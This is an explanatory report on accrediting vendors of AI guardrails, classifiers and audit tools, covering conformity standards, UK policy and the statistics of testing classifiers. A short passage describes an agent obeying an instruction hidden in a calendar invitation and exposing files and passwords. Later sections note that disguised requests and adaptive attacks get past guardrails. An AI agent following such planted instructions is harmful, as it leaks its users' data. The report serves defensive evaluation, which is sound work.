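# Accrediting third-party vendors of AI monitoring and safety tools

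## What safety vendors sell and what accreditation would check

Third-party AI safety vendors sell protective software, monitoring or audits to companies that develop or run AI systems. The buyer, or operator, might be a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a developer with its own model. Accreditation is one way to oversee the outside bodies that assess these products. An authoritative body examines an assessor, such as a test laboratory, and formally decides whether it is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. Regulators have long relied on outside laboratories to test gambling machines, radio equipment and medical devices, but the practice is new for AI.

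The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies sell AI assurance in Britain, with about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. In the trade, "assurance" means measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and telling others the result. Most of these companies also do other work, and *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate of around 80 specialists. The roadmap describes the quality of what all these companies sell as "currently unclear".

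### The products

A guardrail is software around an AI model that blocks, changes or flags inputs, outputs or actions. Lakera, which the security company Check Point bought, makes a typical one. According to Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, the operator's application sends the conversation to the vendor's service, usually after the model has written its reply and before the user sees it. The service returns a true-or-false value, "flagged", and on request lists which detectors fired and their confidence levels. The operator then decides whether to block the reply, warn the user, alert its security staff or do nothing. In Detect mode, the service logs threats but always returns "false", so an operator can watch the traffic for a while without interrupting anyone, but the installed guardrail stops nothing. Trend Micro's equivalent product, described in its *AI Guard API reference*, returns a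 recommendation, "Allow" or "Block", with reasons.

Most guardrails contain a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless. Operators can also use a classifier by itself. OpenAI offers a free one that takes text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Three of the categories concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, a speaker's stated intent to do it, and instructions for it. Somebody still has to choose the score at which to act. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that a proper refusal of a harmful request can set off the flag because it discusses the harmful subject. The people who rely on these scores are often human moderators, who review the content the classifier sends them.

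Screening messages is not enough once the system is an agent, meaning a model that plans and then acts through other software, often with an employee's authority. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, relays an example from F5, a network security company. An attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, and an agent processing the invitation follows it and exposes files and passwords. The agent has permission for every step. Zenity's monitor uses information about what each agent is, what it can reach and what its task is to produce alerts and enforced limits for a corporate security team. F5's product chief, who had an interest in justifying the purchase, says those limits extend only as far as the platform under the agent allows. This matters to anyone who wants to test such a monitor. A tester can often label a single message harmful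 or harmless by reading it, but to label an agent's action, the tester must also know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

Automated audit tools need access to a running system, which they attack to produce a list of the ways it failed. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Dreadnode's platform launches simulated attacks using more than 100 tactics and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. Fiddler's software tries different combinations of model and settings before launch to find the least risky one. Developers rely on these lists to fix their systems. An operator could also give them to a customer or a regulator as evidence of safety, in which case it matters a good deal who chose the attacks.

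In a human-led audit, people examine the system, usually with the help of software. They may ask for training data, the model's parameters, records of changes after launch and documents showing who is responsible for what. According to the UK roadmap, their access ranges from paperwork alone to the full inner workings of the system. They produce a report or certificate that the operator's customers, investors and regulators may all rely on. Two reports labelled "AI audit" may be based on quite different work. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts and found no coherent set of activities that counts as AI assurance. Some interviewees with a background in fields like finance said that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning and shouldn't be used loosely, while others found the word useful with clients.

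### Who owns the vendors

Larger companies have bought many of these firms. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases of AI security start-ups in the 18 months to autumn 2025, worth at least $2 billion in total. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, Check Point about $300 million for Lakera, and F5 $180 million for CalypsoAI. Acquisitions continued through 2026. F5 agreed in December to a deal to buy Zenity for about $700 million, which still needs regulatory approval, and CrowdStrike announced in November that it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode.

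The CrowdStrike deal would give one company both a filter and a test. Besides its testing software, Fiddler has models that block malicious prompts and harmful output while an agent is in use. Dreadnode's tool attacks agents to see what gets through. Once CrowdStrike owns both, a clean result from Dreadnode's tool on a system protected by Fiddler's models would be a form of self-review, because CrowdStrike would be assessing its own product. Fortinet, another security company, acquired a similar mix when it bought Virtue AI, whose products cover both automated validation and protection in use, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026).

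Operators have also been buying safety vendors. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to acquire Promptfoo, whose software finds security flaws in AI models during development, and planned to build it into its own platform for agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). In September the legal-AI company Harvey bought Guardrails AI, whose founders and team joined Harvey's product and engineering staff, according to Harvey's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). A regulator who checks a vendor's independence only once, at the start, may therefore be relying on a finding that a later sale has made out of date, though none of these purchases is evidence that anyone has skewed a result.

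### One chatbot, one classifier

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a public chatbot. Some users write about hurting themselves, and the company wants to show them a crisis line and send their conversations to a trained member of staff. It buys a vendor's classifier, which scores each message for signs of self-harm. The vendor has sent the classifier to a laboratory, which tested it on messages whose correct labels were known and reported its miss rate (the share of harmful messages it failed to flag) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless messages it flagged). An accreditation body oversees the laboratory.

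| Step | What it produces | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|
| The operator buys the classifier | A self-harm score for each message | The operator pays the vendor |
| The laboratory tests the classifier | A report with a miss rate and a false alarm rate | The vendor pays the laboratory |
| The accreditation body assesses the laboratory | A finding that the laboratory is competent and impartial for listed tests | The laboratory pays the accreditation body |
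| The regulator accepts or rejects the laboratory's report | Permission to rely on the classifier, or a demand for more evidence | Taxpayers fund the regulator |

In the second and third rows, the party being examined pays its examiner, which can bias the results. The user, who could be hurt by a miss, deals only with the operator and probably does not know the other parties exist.

### What each credential promises

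*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. If the laboratory reports that the chatbot's classifier missed 8 of every 100 harmful messages, that test result means only that the stated procedure produced that number, and whether the miss rate is tolerable is a separate question.

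In certification, an independent assessor states that a product has been shown to meet specified requirements, such as a miss rate of no more than 5 in 100. A certificate is therefore only as useful as the requirements behind it, and a vendor can hold a genuine certificate for meeting weak ones. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

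Accreditation applies to the laboratory that tests a classifier, not to the classifier. It formally demonstrates that the laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent "in performing specific conformity assessment activities". The laboratory's scope of accreditation lists the tests for which it has shown competence, so a laboratory whose scope covers self-harm classifiers for English text has not shown that it can test agent monitors, or even the same classifier in Portuguese.

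Registration and licensing determine who may trade at all. According to the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a person in the United States registers by giving the state a name, an address and a description of the services offered, and no one checks their training. A regulator could use a similar register of AI laboratories to find whom to call after a failure, but for little else. Under licensing, a laboratory without a licence could not lawfully test the classifier for customers, however good its methods.

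A credential's name is an unreliable guide to what it means. American states certify nurse aides, but nobody may do the job in federally regulated nursing homes without the certificate, so the National Governors Association counts it as a licence in substance. The UK government uses "professional registration" for an assessment of a person's skills and experience against professional standards, which is close to the opposite of the American sense. A reader of an AI law therefore has to check what the holder of a credential had to prove and what people without it may not do.

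"Third party" is also ambiguous. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the laboratory in the example is a third party because it is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the classifier, regardless of who contracts with whom. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers with no contractual relationship to the company under review, so by their definition the vendor's payment makes the laboratory a second party. A statute that requires third-party testing without defining the term leaves open whether the vendor may pay for it.

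### Why buyers struggle to judge quality

Before buying a safety tool, a customer can check its speed more easily than its accuracy. Fiddler advertises that its filters add less than 80 milliseconds to a request, which any customer can time in an afternoon. Lakera promises "industry-leading accuracy" in its integration guide, a phrase that no customer can test. Its technical documentation says that customers at full scale, after calibration, typically see a false alarm rate below 0.5%, and that accuracy measured "on a small or untuned setup is not representative". That may well be sound engineering advice, but a small, untuned setup is what most buyers have when they are deciding whether to buy. Lakera also does not give a miss rate alongside the 0.5%, and a low false alarm rate alone does not show that a tool is accurate, since a tool that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

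The chatbot operator could run its own trial, but it would need many labeled messages to judge the classifier well. If one message in a thousand shows a real risk of self-harm, a trial on 2,000 messages will contain about two such cases, and a classifier that catches both could still be a poor one. To collect a hundred cases, people would have to read and label about 100,000 messages. Ordinary use would not solve this problem, because users complain about false alarms, but a missed message stays in the log with all the harmless ones, and the operator may learn of it only after somebody has come to harm.

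What an operator learns about a vendor's tool can go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its classifier and warns that policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibration. An operator that sets its threshold carefully could be running a different classifier a few months later.

Companies buying audits also have little evidence on which to judge the quality of an assurance provider, Groves and colleagues found. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that a speaker at one of its events raised the same worry, that no clear framework sets out which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. For the most advanced models, the supply of outside assessors is still nascent and includes few organisations, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body.

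A chatbot's operator picks the classifier, so the user is much like a patient in an ambulance, who cannot select the crew. That example comes from a framework by OPLR (2025), the office that reviews occupational licensing in the US state of Utah, which considers whether the person exposed to the harm can choose the provider. The framework also treats ordinary market pressure as sufficient where potential harm is low, and counts oversight by large, sophisticated employers as a reason for lighter regulation. This gives some support to the objection that operators are companies and will stop buying from vendors of bad tools. A big operator with its own data scientists can label 100,000 messages, but an operator that mainly wants a document to show its regulator has no strong reason to pay for a harder test.

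A regulator that steps in must determine whether the tool works and whether the assessor that vouches for it can be trusted. The answers can differ. An honest and skilled laboratory may correctly report that a classifier misses a third of the messages it should catch, and a firm may certify an excellent classifier after barely running it. Accreditation directly addresses whether the assessor can be trusted. It helps show whether the tool works only if the accredited laboratory also has a good test, with messages that resemble what distressed people write to chatbots.

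Opinion is divided on whether AI is ready for accreditation. When BSI, the UK's national standards body, published a standard for the bodies that certify companies' AI management, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers, many of them AI developers (BSI, 2025). BSI sells such certification, so it gains if customers insist on vetted auditors. About six weeks later, the UK government announced that it had considered accrediting assurance firms but decided the market was not yet mature enough, because services varied too much for general requirements and few standards existed for an accredited firm to apply. It chose to start with the skills and ethics of individual auditors. In the United States, several proposals would have government approve outside assessors known as independent verification organizations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment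 Right* cautioned in September 2026 that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

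## How an accreditation system works

Any group can call itself an accreditation body, so a regulator needs to know who accredited the laboratory that tested, for example, a chatbot operator's classifier. Governments therefore recognise particular bodies. The UK government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the country's only national accreditation body, and EU law also allows just one per member state. In the United States, several bodies compete, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and each agency that relies on accredited results decides whose accreditations to accept. Competition lets laboratories choose a body based on price and expertise, but it also lets them look for a lenient one.

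### The standard behind each link

ISO and IEC publish a separate standard for each kind of body in the chain.

| Body | Who examines it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body, such as UKAS or ANAB | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Testing laboratory | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certifier | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Certifier of AI management systems | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 |
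| Certifier of individual auditors | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Vendor or operator | Laboratory or certifier | The requirements of the particular test or certificate |

Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body may not sell advice to the laboratories and certifiers it assesses, or offer the same services they do. Assessors visit a laboratory and report what they find, and someone else decides whether to accredit it.

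To be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory has to show that its methods suit their purpose, that its staff can carry them out and that it knows how uncertain its results are. It must also identify and deal with threats to its impartiality, but it doesn't have to be independent of the company whose product it tests. Manufacturers' in-house laboratories hold this accreditation, and a guardrail vendor's laboratory could too. A regulator who wants an outside tester has to require that separately.

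The rules for product certifiers, in ISO/IEC 17065, are stricter on this point. A certifier cannot certify a product that it designed, made or sold, or that it advised the client on. The certifier in the chatbot example would refuse the certificate, since 8 misses in 100 exceed the permitted 5.

Other certifiers examine how a company is run, under ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for certifiers that examine how a company manages AI. These certifiers may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out its internal audits, even under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. One year is little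 experience for judging an unfamiliar system, but the audit team as a whole must have the skills for the client's kind of AI, such as language processing.

### Accepting another country's results

If a British laboratory tests the classifier and the vendor wants to sell it in Japan, a Japanese regulator needs a reason to trust a laboratory it has never visited. Accreditation bodies examine each other to provide that reason. Evaluators from foreign accreditation bodies check UKAS, the British accreditation body, against ISO/IEC 17011, usually through a regional group. If UKAS passes, it can sign a recognition arrangement for named activities, such as testing, and the other signatories then treat its accreditations for those activities as equivalent to their own.

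Two worldwide arrangements, both dating from 2000, operated until the end of 2025. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum covered certification. The two organisations voted in 2019 to form a single one, according to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over on 1 January 2026 with one arrangement for all these activities. It kept the peer evaluations and existing accreditations. The older marks on certificates remain valid until at least January 2029, according to ANAB's *The Transition to Global ACI*.

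UKAS slightly overstates the principle when it describes it as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The signatories are accreditation bodies, so a government still has to write acceptance into its own rules. Recognition also covers only the laboratory's competence, so the Japanese regulator could accept the British miss rate as accurate and still reject the classifier because Japan's limit is lower. Evaluators also have some reason to be lenient with each other, because their own organisations are evaluated in turn.

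BSI, the UK standards body, has three accreditations to certify companies' AI management: from UKAS, from the Dutch accreditation body and, since March 2026, from ANAB. BSI (2026) presents this as a world first. Two of them would add little if one were enough everywhere, so BSI presumably expects some customers to prefer an accreditation body they know.

### One laboratory's accreditation

When the laboratory in the chatbot example first applies, it lists the exact work it wants covered rather than asking for approval as an "AI tester". That work might be measuring the miss rate and false alarm rate of self-harm classifiers on English text by the laboratory's own written method. The accreditation body must then find assessors who understand the work, which can be hard in a new field. UKAS reported in 2025 that before it could accredit certifiers of AI management, it had to set up a technical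 committee to define good practice and hire outside specialists.

The assessors first read the laboratory's test method, its rules for labelling messages, its staff training records and its evidence that the method measures what the laboratory claims. They also look at how the laboratory calculates uncertainty. If it tests 200 harmful messages and the classifier misses 16, the miss rate is 8%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 13%. A report that gave only the 8% figure would mislead a buyer. The assessors also ask who owns the laboratory and whether it earns money by advising the vendors it tests.

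Next, the assessors watch the vendor's staff run a test. They might ask an analyst to explain why a message counts as harmful, or pick an old report and trace its miss rate back to the raw results. Watching a test can reveal shortcuts that don't appear in the documents, although staff who know they are being watched tend to follow the procedure.

A proficiency test compares the laboratory with others. An organiser gives all of them the same item, collects their results and scores each one by its distance from a reference value:

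z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the amount of variation the organiser considers normal. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for corrective action.

For a self-harm classifier, the organiser could send twelve laboratories the same software, the same 1,000 unlabelled messages and a written definition of what counts as a risk. If the reference miss rate is 12%, σ is 1.5 percentage points and one laboratory reports 8%, its score is (8 − 12) / 1.5, or about −2.7. When the laboratory investigates, it might find that its staff labelled indirect messages ("they'd all be better off") as harmless. The classifier also passed those messages, so the laboratory counted them as correct results instead of misses.

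Proficiency testing can expose a mistake that nobody inside the laboratory would notice. It works less well if the reference value is the average of the participants' results, because if all the laboratories misread indirect messages, they would all get good scores. A new field may also have too few laboratories to compare. ISO/IEC 17025 requires proficiency testing only where it is available and appropriate, so the first laboratories in a field could be accredited without it.

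Once the laboratory has corrected any faults, the accreditation body grants it a scope and usually publishes that scope as a schedule, which can be long. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI's management-system certification is 34 pages long, and the April 2026 version was issue 191. It lists each office separately, with a full row of ticks for Dubai and one tick for Reston, Virginia. A buyer can't learn these details from the UKAS mark on a certificate alone.

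Accreditation also expires. ISO/IEC 17011 requires a full reassessment at least every five years, with visits at least every two years in between, and the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw a scope. This schedule suits laboratories whose methods change slowly, but a laboratory that tests AI may need to rewrite its method several times between visits, and each substantial change could require a new review by the assessors.

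### What an AI management certificate covers

The most active area of AI accreditation so far is management systems, and the resulting certificates are easy to mistake for product approvals. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* says these cover areas including leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance evaluation. UKAS ran a pilot for bodies that certify companies against the standard, and observed their auditors working in Britain, the United States, China and India. It gave BSI the first accreditation in November 2025. Others followed, including ISOQAR in March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The pilot has ended and applications are open.

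ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum miss rate. Suppose the chatbot operator requires staff to measure the classifier every quarter and a manager to sign off the result. One quarter, the classifier misses 40 of every 100 harmful messages, and the manager signs anyway, noting that users can also press a button for help. An auditor who finds a written risk assessment, complete records and a signature could conclude that the operator meets the standard. A good auditor would question the manager about the miss rate, but the standard has no limit to compare it with.

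The certificate still has some value. An auditor would have grounds to object if the operator had never measured the classifier, so a certified operator is less likely to have skipped measurement entirely. The certificate is evidence about the operator's habits, and a buyer would need a separate test to learn how well the guardrail works.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires a management system certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services", so a vendor would be misusing the certificate's logo if it put the logo beside accuracy claims for its guardrail. The certificate must also identify the version of the vendor's statement of applicability. This document, which a careful buyer would ask to see, lists which of the management standard's controls the vendor uses and explains why it left out the rest. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can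 reuse the management system certificate to avoid duplicate checks, but it still needs a test of the product.

### The UK's choice

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes that firms use, such as bias audits, and accrediting the firms themselves. It excluded the certification of AI products from the comparison, so none of the three options would directly establish whether a guardrail works.

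The government chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two options. Process certification was also difficult because firms combine methods differently for each client, good practice is still changing, and a certified process is awkward to update. The government did think that having accredited certifiers certify assurance firms' own management was perhaps the most feasible way to improve the firms in the near term. This would help a firm deliver a consistent service, but it would not ensure that the firm's tests are good.

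The UK government thought it was too early to set up a regulated industry body for the profession, so it planned a consortium that would first develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from the companies they examine. AI auditing could then become the first specialism with a professional certificate. The plan was modelled on cybersecurity, where the UK Cyber Security Council already sets a standard for individual competence.

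At that point, no UKAS-accredited organisation offered a certificate of skill in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a certification company, says it became the first in August 2026, with certificates for people who implement or audit management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors it certifies have shown that they can examine how a company manages AI, which is a different skill from testing a classifier.

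The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. UKAS and BSI know the accreditation system well, but both earn money from accreditation or certification, so they have a stake in the consortium's recommendations. The consortium's first-year tasks include developing a process for registering practitioners who follow the code.

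A month later Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who abolished the department responsible for the roadmap. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had launched the consortium, kept the AI brief and gained a seat at cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, moved into the Cabinet Office, but it does not mention AI assurance.

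The new government has continued work under the roadmap but hasn't made assurance firms a visible priority. In September the trade association techUK described the consortium as moving "from ambition to delivery" in *One year on* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement, part of an £11 million fund promised in the roadmap, was asking for evidence on testing until 9 October. Ministers have put more public emphasis on the state's own testers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that government must keep the expertise to understand the risks of advanced AI "for itself".

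### Whether accreditation is premature

If experts don't agree on how to test a guardrail, accrediting a laboratory may make its method look more widely accepted than it is. The UK government raised this concern about process certification, which it said may "risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". The call for evidence suggests that this concern remained a year later. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) says that answers to the call would help decide which testing problems the new centre tackles first.

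Some practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues felt that standards narrow what an assessor looks at and can find. Interviewees disagreed about who should accredit or certify people in the field, and warned that certification might not make practices uniform enough to raise their quality. The researchers concluded that certification is "not a silver bullet", though participants did call for practitioners and teams to be accredited and certified.

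BSI's chief executive, Susan Taylor Martin, argues that buyers need a way to tell credible AI governance from "unchecked claims" now, while companies are adopting AI. The roadmap gives some support to the case against waiting. It cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, although that claim is heavily hedged. UKAS defends learning by doing, and describes its joint work with other organisations as a "living laboratory" for testing and refining approaches. Officials in Singapore and lawmakers in some US states have also decided not to wait.

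In July 2026 Simpson (2026) announced the first AI accreditation from CREST, a membership body that accredits cybersecurity firms. It covers an area CREST could already assess, how security firms govern their own use of AI, including in penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). More than 50 members had begun the process. An accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems, which is a harder problem, is due later, with requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. CREST has shown that an accreditor can write rules for AI while the field is still changing.

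ISAE 3000 is accountants' general standard for assurance work. The head of technology policy at ICAEW, an accountancy body, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assessors can apply it to AI, though people may debate whether it is sufficient. An assessor using the standard still needs suitable criteria to judge the system against, so it does not replace the missing test for guardrails.

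ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use a method it developed itself if it can show that the method is fit for purpose. Accreditation therefore doesn't have to wait for an agreed test, but results from different laboratories may not be comparable. Two accredited laboratories could follow their own methods correctly and report miss rates of 8% and 20% for the same classifier, and the vendor would advertise the 8%. Early accreditation is easiest to defend for checks on conduct, such as independence and record-keeping. For miss rates, it is safer if the regulator names the method it will accept.

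Someone has to write that method, or at least the requirements for it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that meet them, and government purchasing would create the first demand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, which currently centres on security research.

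### The cost to small firms

Accreditation could also leave the market to large companies. The roadmap's evidence comes from cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria scheme. A 2021 survey found that approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Those firms were certifying security products, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an AI laboratory would face.

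Some of the burden on certifiers of AI management systems comes from ISO/IEC 42006, which requires them to have insurance, bars them from outsourcing audits and requires team leaders who have already taken part in several audits. A large certifier can move experienced people over from its other work. The first seven bodies in the UKAS pilot included BSI, Intertek, LRQA and TÜV UK, which all belong to large international groups, though a list of early applicants doesn't show how many small firms wanted to apply but gave up.

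A recognised mark can also help a small firm that lacks a large consultancy's reputation, because buyers who have never heard of the firm have little else to judge it by. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that certification would help British firms win private contracts as well as public ones. They also want the government to keep supporting Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free testing software, so that new firms don't each have to build their own. A regulator could also accept narrow scopes of accreditation, so that a small laboratory that only tests self-harm classifiers pays only for an assessment of that test.

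## How to test whether a guardrail or classifier works

When a laboratory tests the chatbot operator's self-harm classifier on labelled messages, it counts four outcomes. The classifier either flags a harmful message (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN). It either flags a harmless message (a false positive, FP) or lets it through (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

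miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it is the measure staff notice when they read flagged messages. Many studies report the detection rate, or recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

All of these measures depend on the threshold, the score at which the operator flags a message. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. A vendor can therefore get almost any miss rate by accepting enough false alarms, so a miss rate means very little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

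### When harm is rare

Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, show a real risk of self-harm. The classifier misses 5% of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 950 harmful messages, misses 50, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only 950 of the day's 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of about 8.7%.

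With m for the miss rate, f for the false alarm rate and π for the base rate (the share of all messages that are harmful), the general formula is:

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

If the laboratory tested the same classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, as many researchers do, the different mix alone would change its precision to about 99%.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, expresses the problem as the rate at which a tool flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, this ratio must be at least 99. At the chatbot's base rate of 0.1% it must be at least 999, and the classifier in the example has a ratio of 95. Even a classifier that caught every true case would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% to reach 999.

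The operator can move the threshold, but each setting has a cost. These hypothetical settings all belong to one classifier:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful messages missed per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 15% | 0.1% | 150 | 999 | 46% |

The best setting depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot only displays a crisis line, 9,990 unnecessary displays do little harm, and the low threshold may be right. If trained staff have to read every flagged conversation and each can read 200 a day, the medium setting needs 55 people, and most of what they read will be harmless.

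*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well AI models spot false references in research papers, shows the same effect. If 2% of references are false, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags as false are actually genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer false references, but its flags are more than twice as likely to be correct because it raises far fewer false alarms.

An operator that used its flags to measure how much self-harm its users discuss would also count 10,940 messages a day when the true figure is 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, for rare harms, false alarms distort such a count much more than misses do. If the operator knows the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f, it can correct the count by subtracting f from the share of messages flagged and dividing the result by (1 − m − f). But the corrected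 estimate is sensitive to small errors in f. If the operator believed that f was 0.9% when it was really 1%, the estimate would be about double the true figure.

Misses are even harder to measure in live use. The 50 missed messages are among 989,060 that the classifier let through, about one in 20,000, so a laboratory has to collect or write harmful messages for the test.

### How many test cases are enough

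If a classifier catches all 300 harmful messages in a test, the result shows only that its true miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A classifier with a 1% miss rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300. Medical researchers use the same reasoning for drug side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the "rule of three": after no events in n cases, the upper limit on the event rate is 3/n.

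The exact limit is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula like this because it allows other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence, the same 300 clean results only support a miss rate below 1.5%. A single miss among the 300 would raise the 95% limit to about 1.6%. A laboratory would need about 3,000 harmful messages and no misses to support a miss rate below 0.1%.

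These limits apply to the group as a whole. If the 300 messages are split evenly among three languages, finding no misses supports only a miss rate below about 3% in each language. The calculation also assumes that the messages are drawn independently from the kind the classifier will process in use. Rewording 30 messages ten times each produces 300 test cases, but they provide much less information than messages from 300 people. For example, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a large comparison of guardrails, includes one set of 9,069 prompts that all derive from eleven original requests, only one of them harmless.

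### One person, many attempts

Someone who keeps trying can still get past a filter that has a low miss rate per message. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because misses cluster by kind of message and resending the same message will usually produce the same score. Waibl and colleagues tested thirteen ways of disguising a request, and the median system caught only 11.6% of requests that used one of them. Someone who used that disguise would get through quickly and repeatedly, while someone who never thought of it might fail every time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites research in which attackers beat twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. The 63% figure is therefore a warning about scale and shouldn't appear on a certificate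 as a prediction. An operator can also lower the real figure by suspending an account after several flags.

Clustering matters differently for the self-harm classifier, because the operator needs to catch only one of a distressed person's messages to offer help. If a person writes three messages and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each, it will miss all three for only one person in 8,000. But if it tends to miss a particular style of writing, such as indirect hints, it may miss all three for as many as one person in 20. A test on single messages cannot distinguish these cases, so the laboratory would have to test whole conversations and report misses separately for each style of writing.

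### What independent comparisons have found

The BELLS project, at a Paris centre for AI safety, has published two comparisons that reached different conclusions. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised products with general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test set contained 990 plain prompts, graded as benign, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions of them. LLM Guard, one of the specialised products, caught at most 3.3% of the plainly worded harmful requests in any of eleven categories. GPT-4 caught all of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those seeking expert advice. The researchers concluded that a model's general ability matters more than special training.

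In 2026 Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that the best specialised products had caught up with general models at detecting harmful messages. Their main test of incoming messages used 100 harmful examples in each of eleven categories and 300 harmless examples, all clear-cut. They ran it five times. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful messages with no false alarms. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, and took almost four times as long per message.

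Better products explain part of the change, but in 2026 the researchers also began testing each specialised product only on the job it was mainly built for. The 2025 comparison had tested Prompt Guard, which Meta trained to recognise attacks on a model, on plainly worded harmful requests that contained no attack, and it missed nearly all of them. A poor score on a job the product wasn't built for is useful to a buyer who planned to use it for that job, but it is little evidence of whether the product does its intended job.

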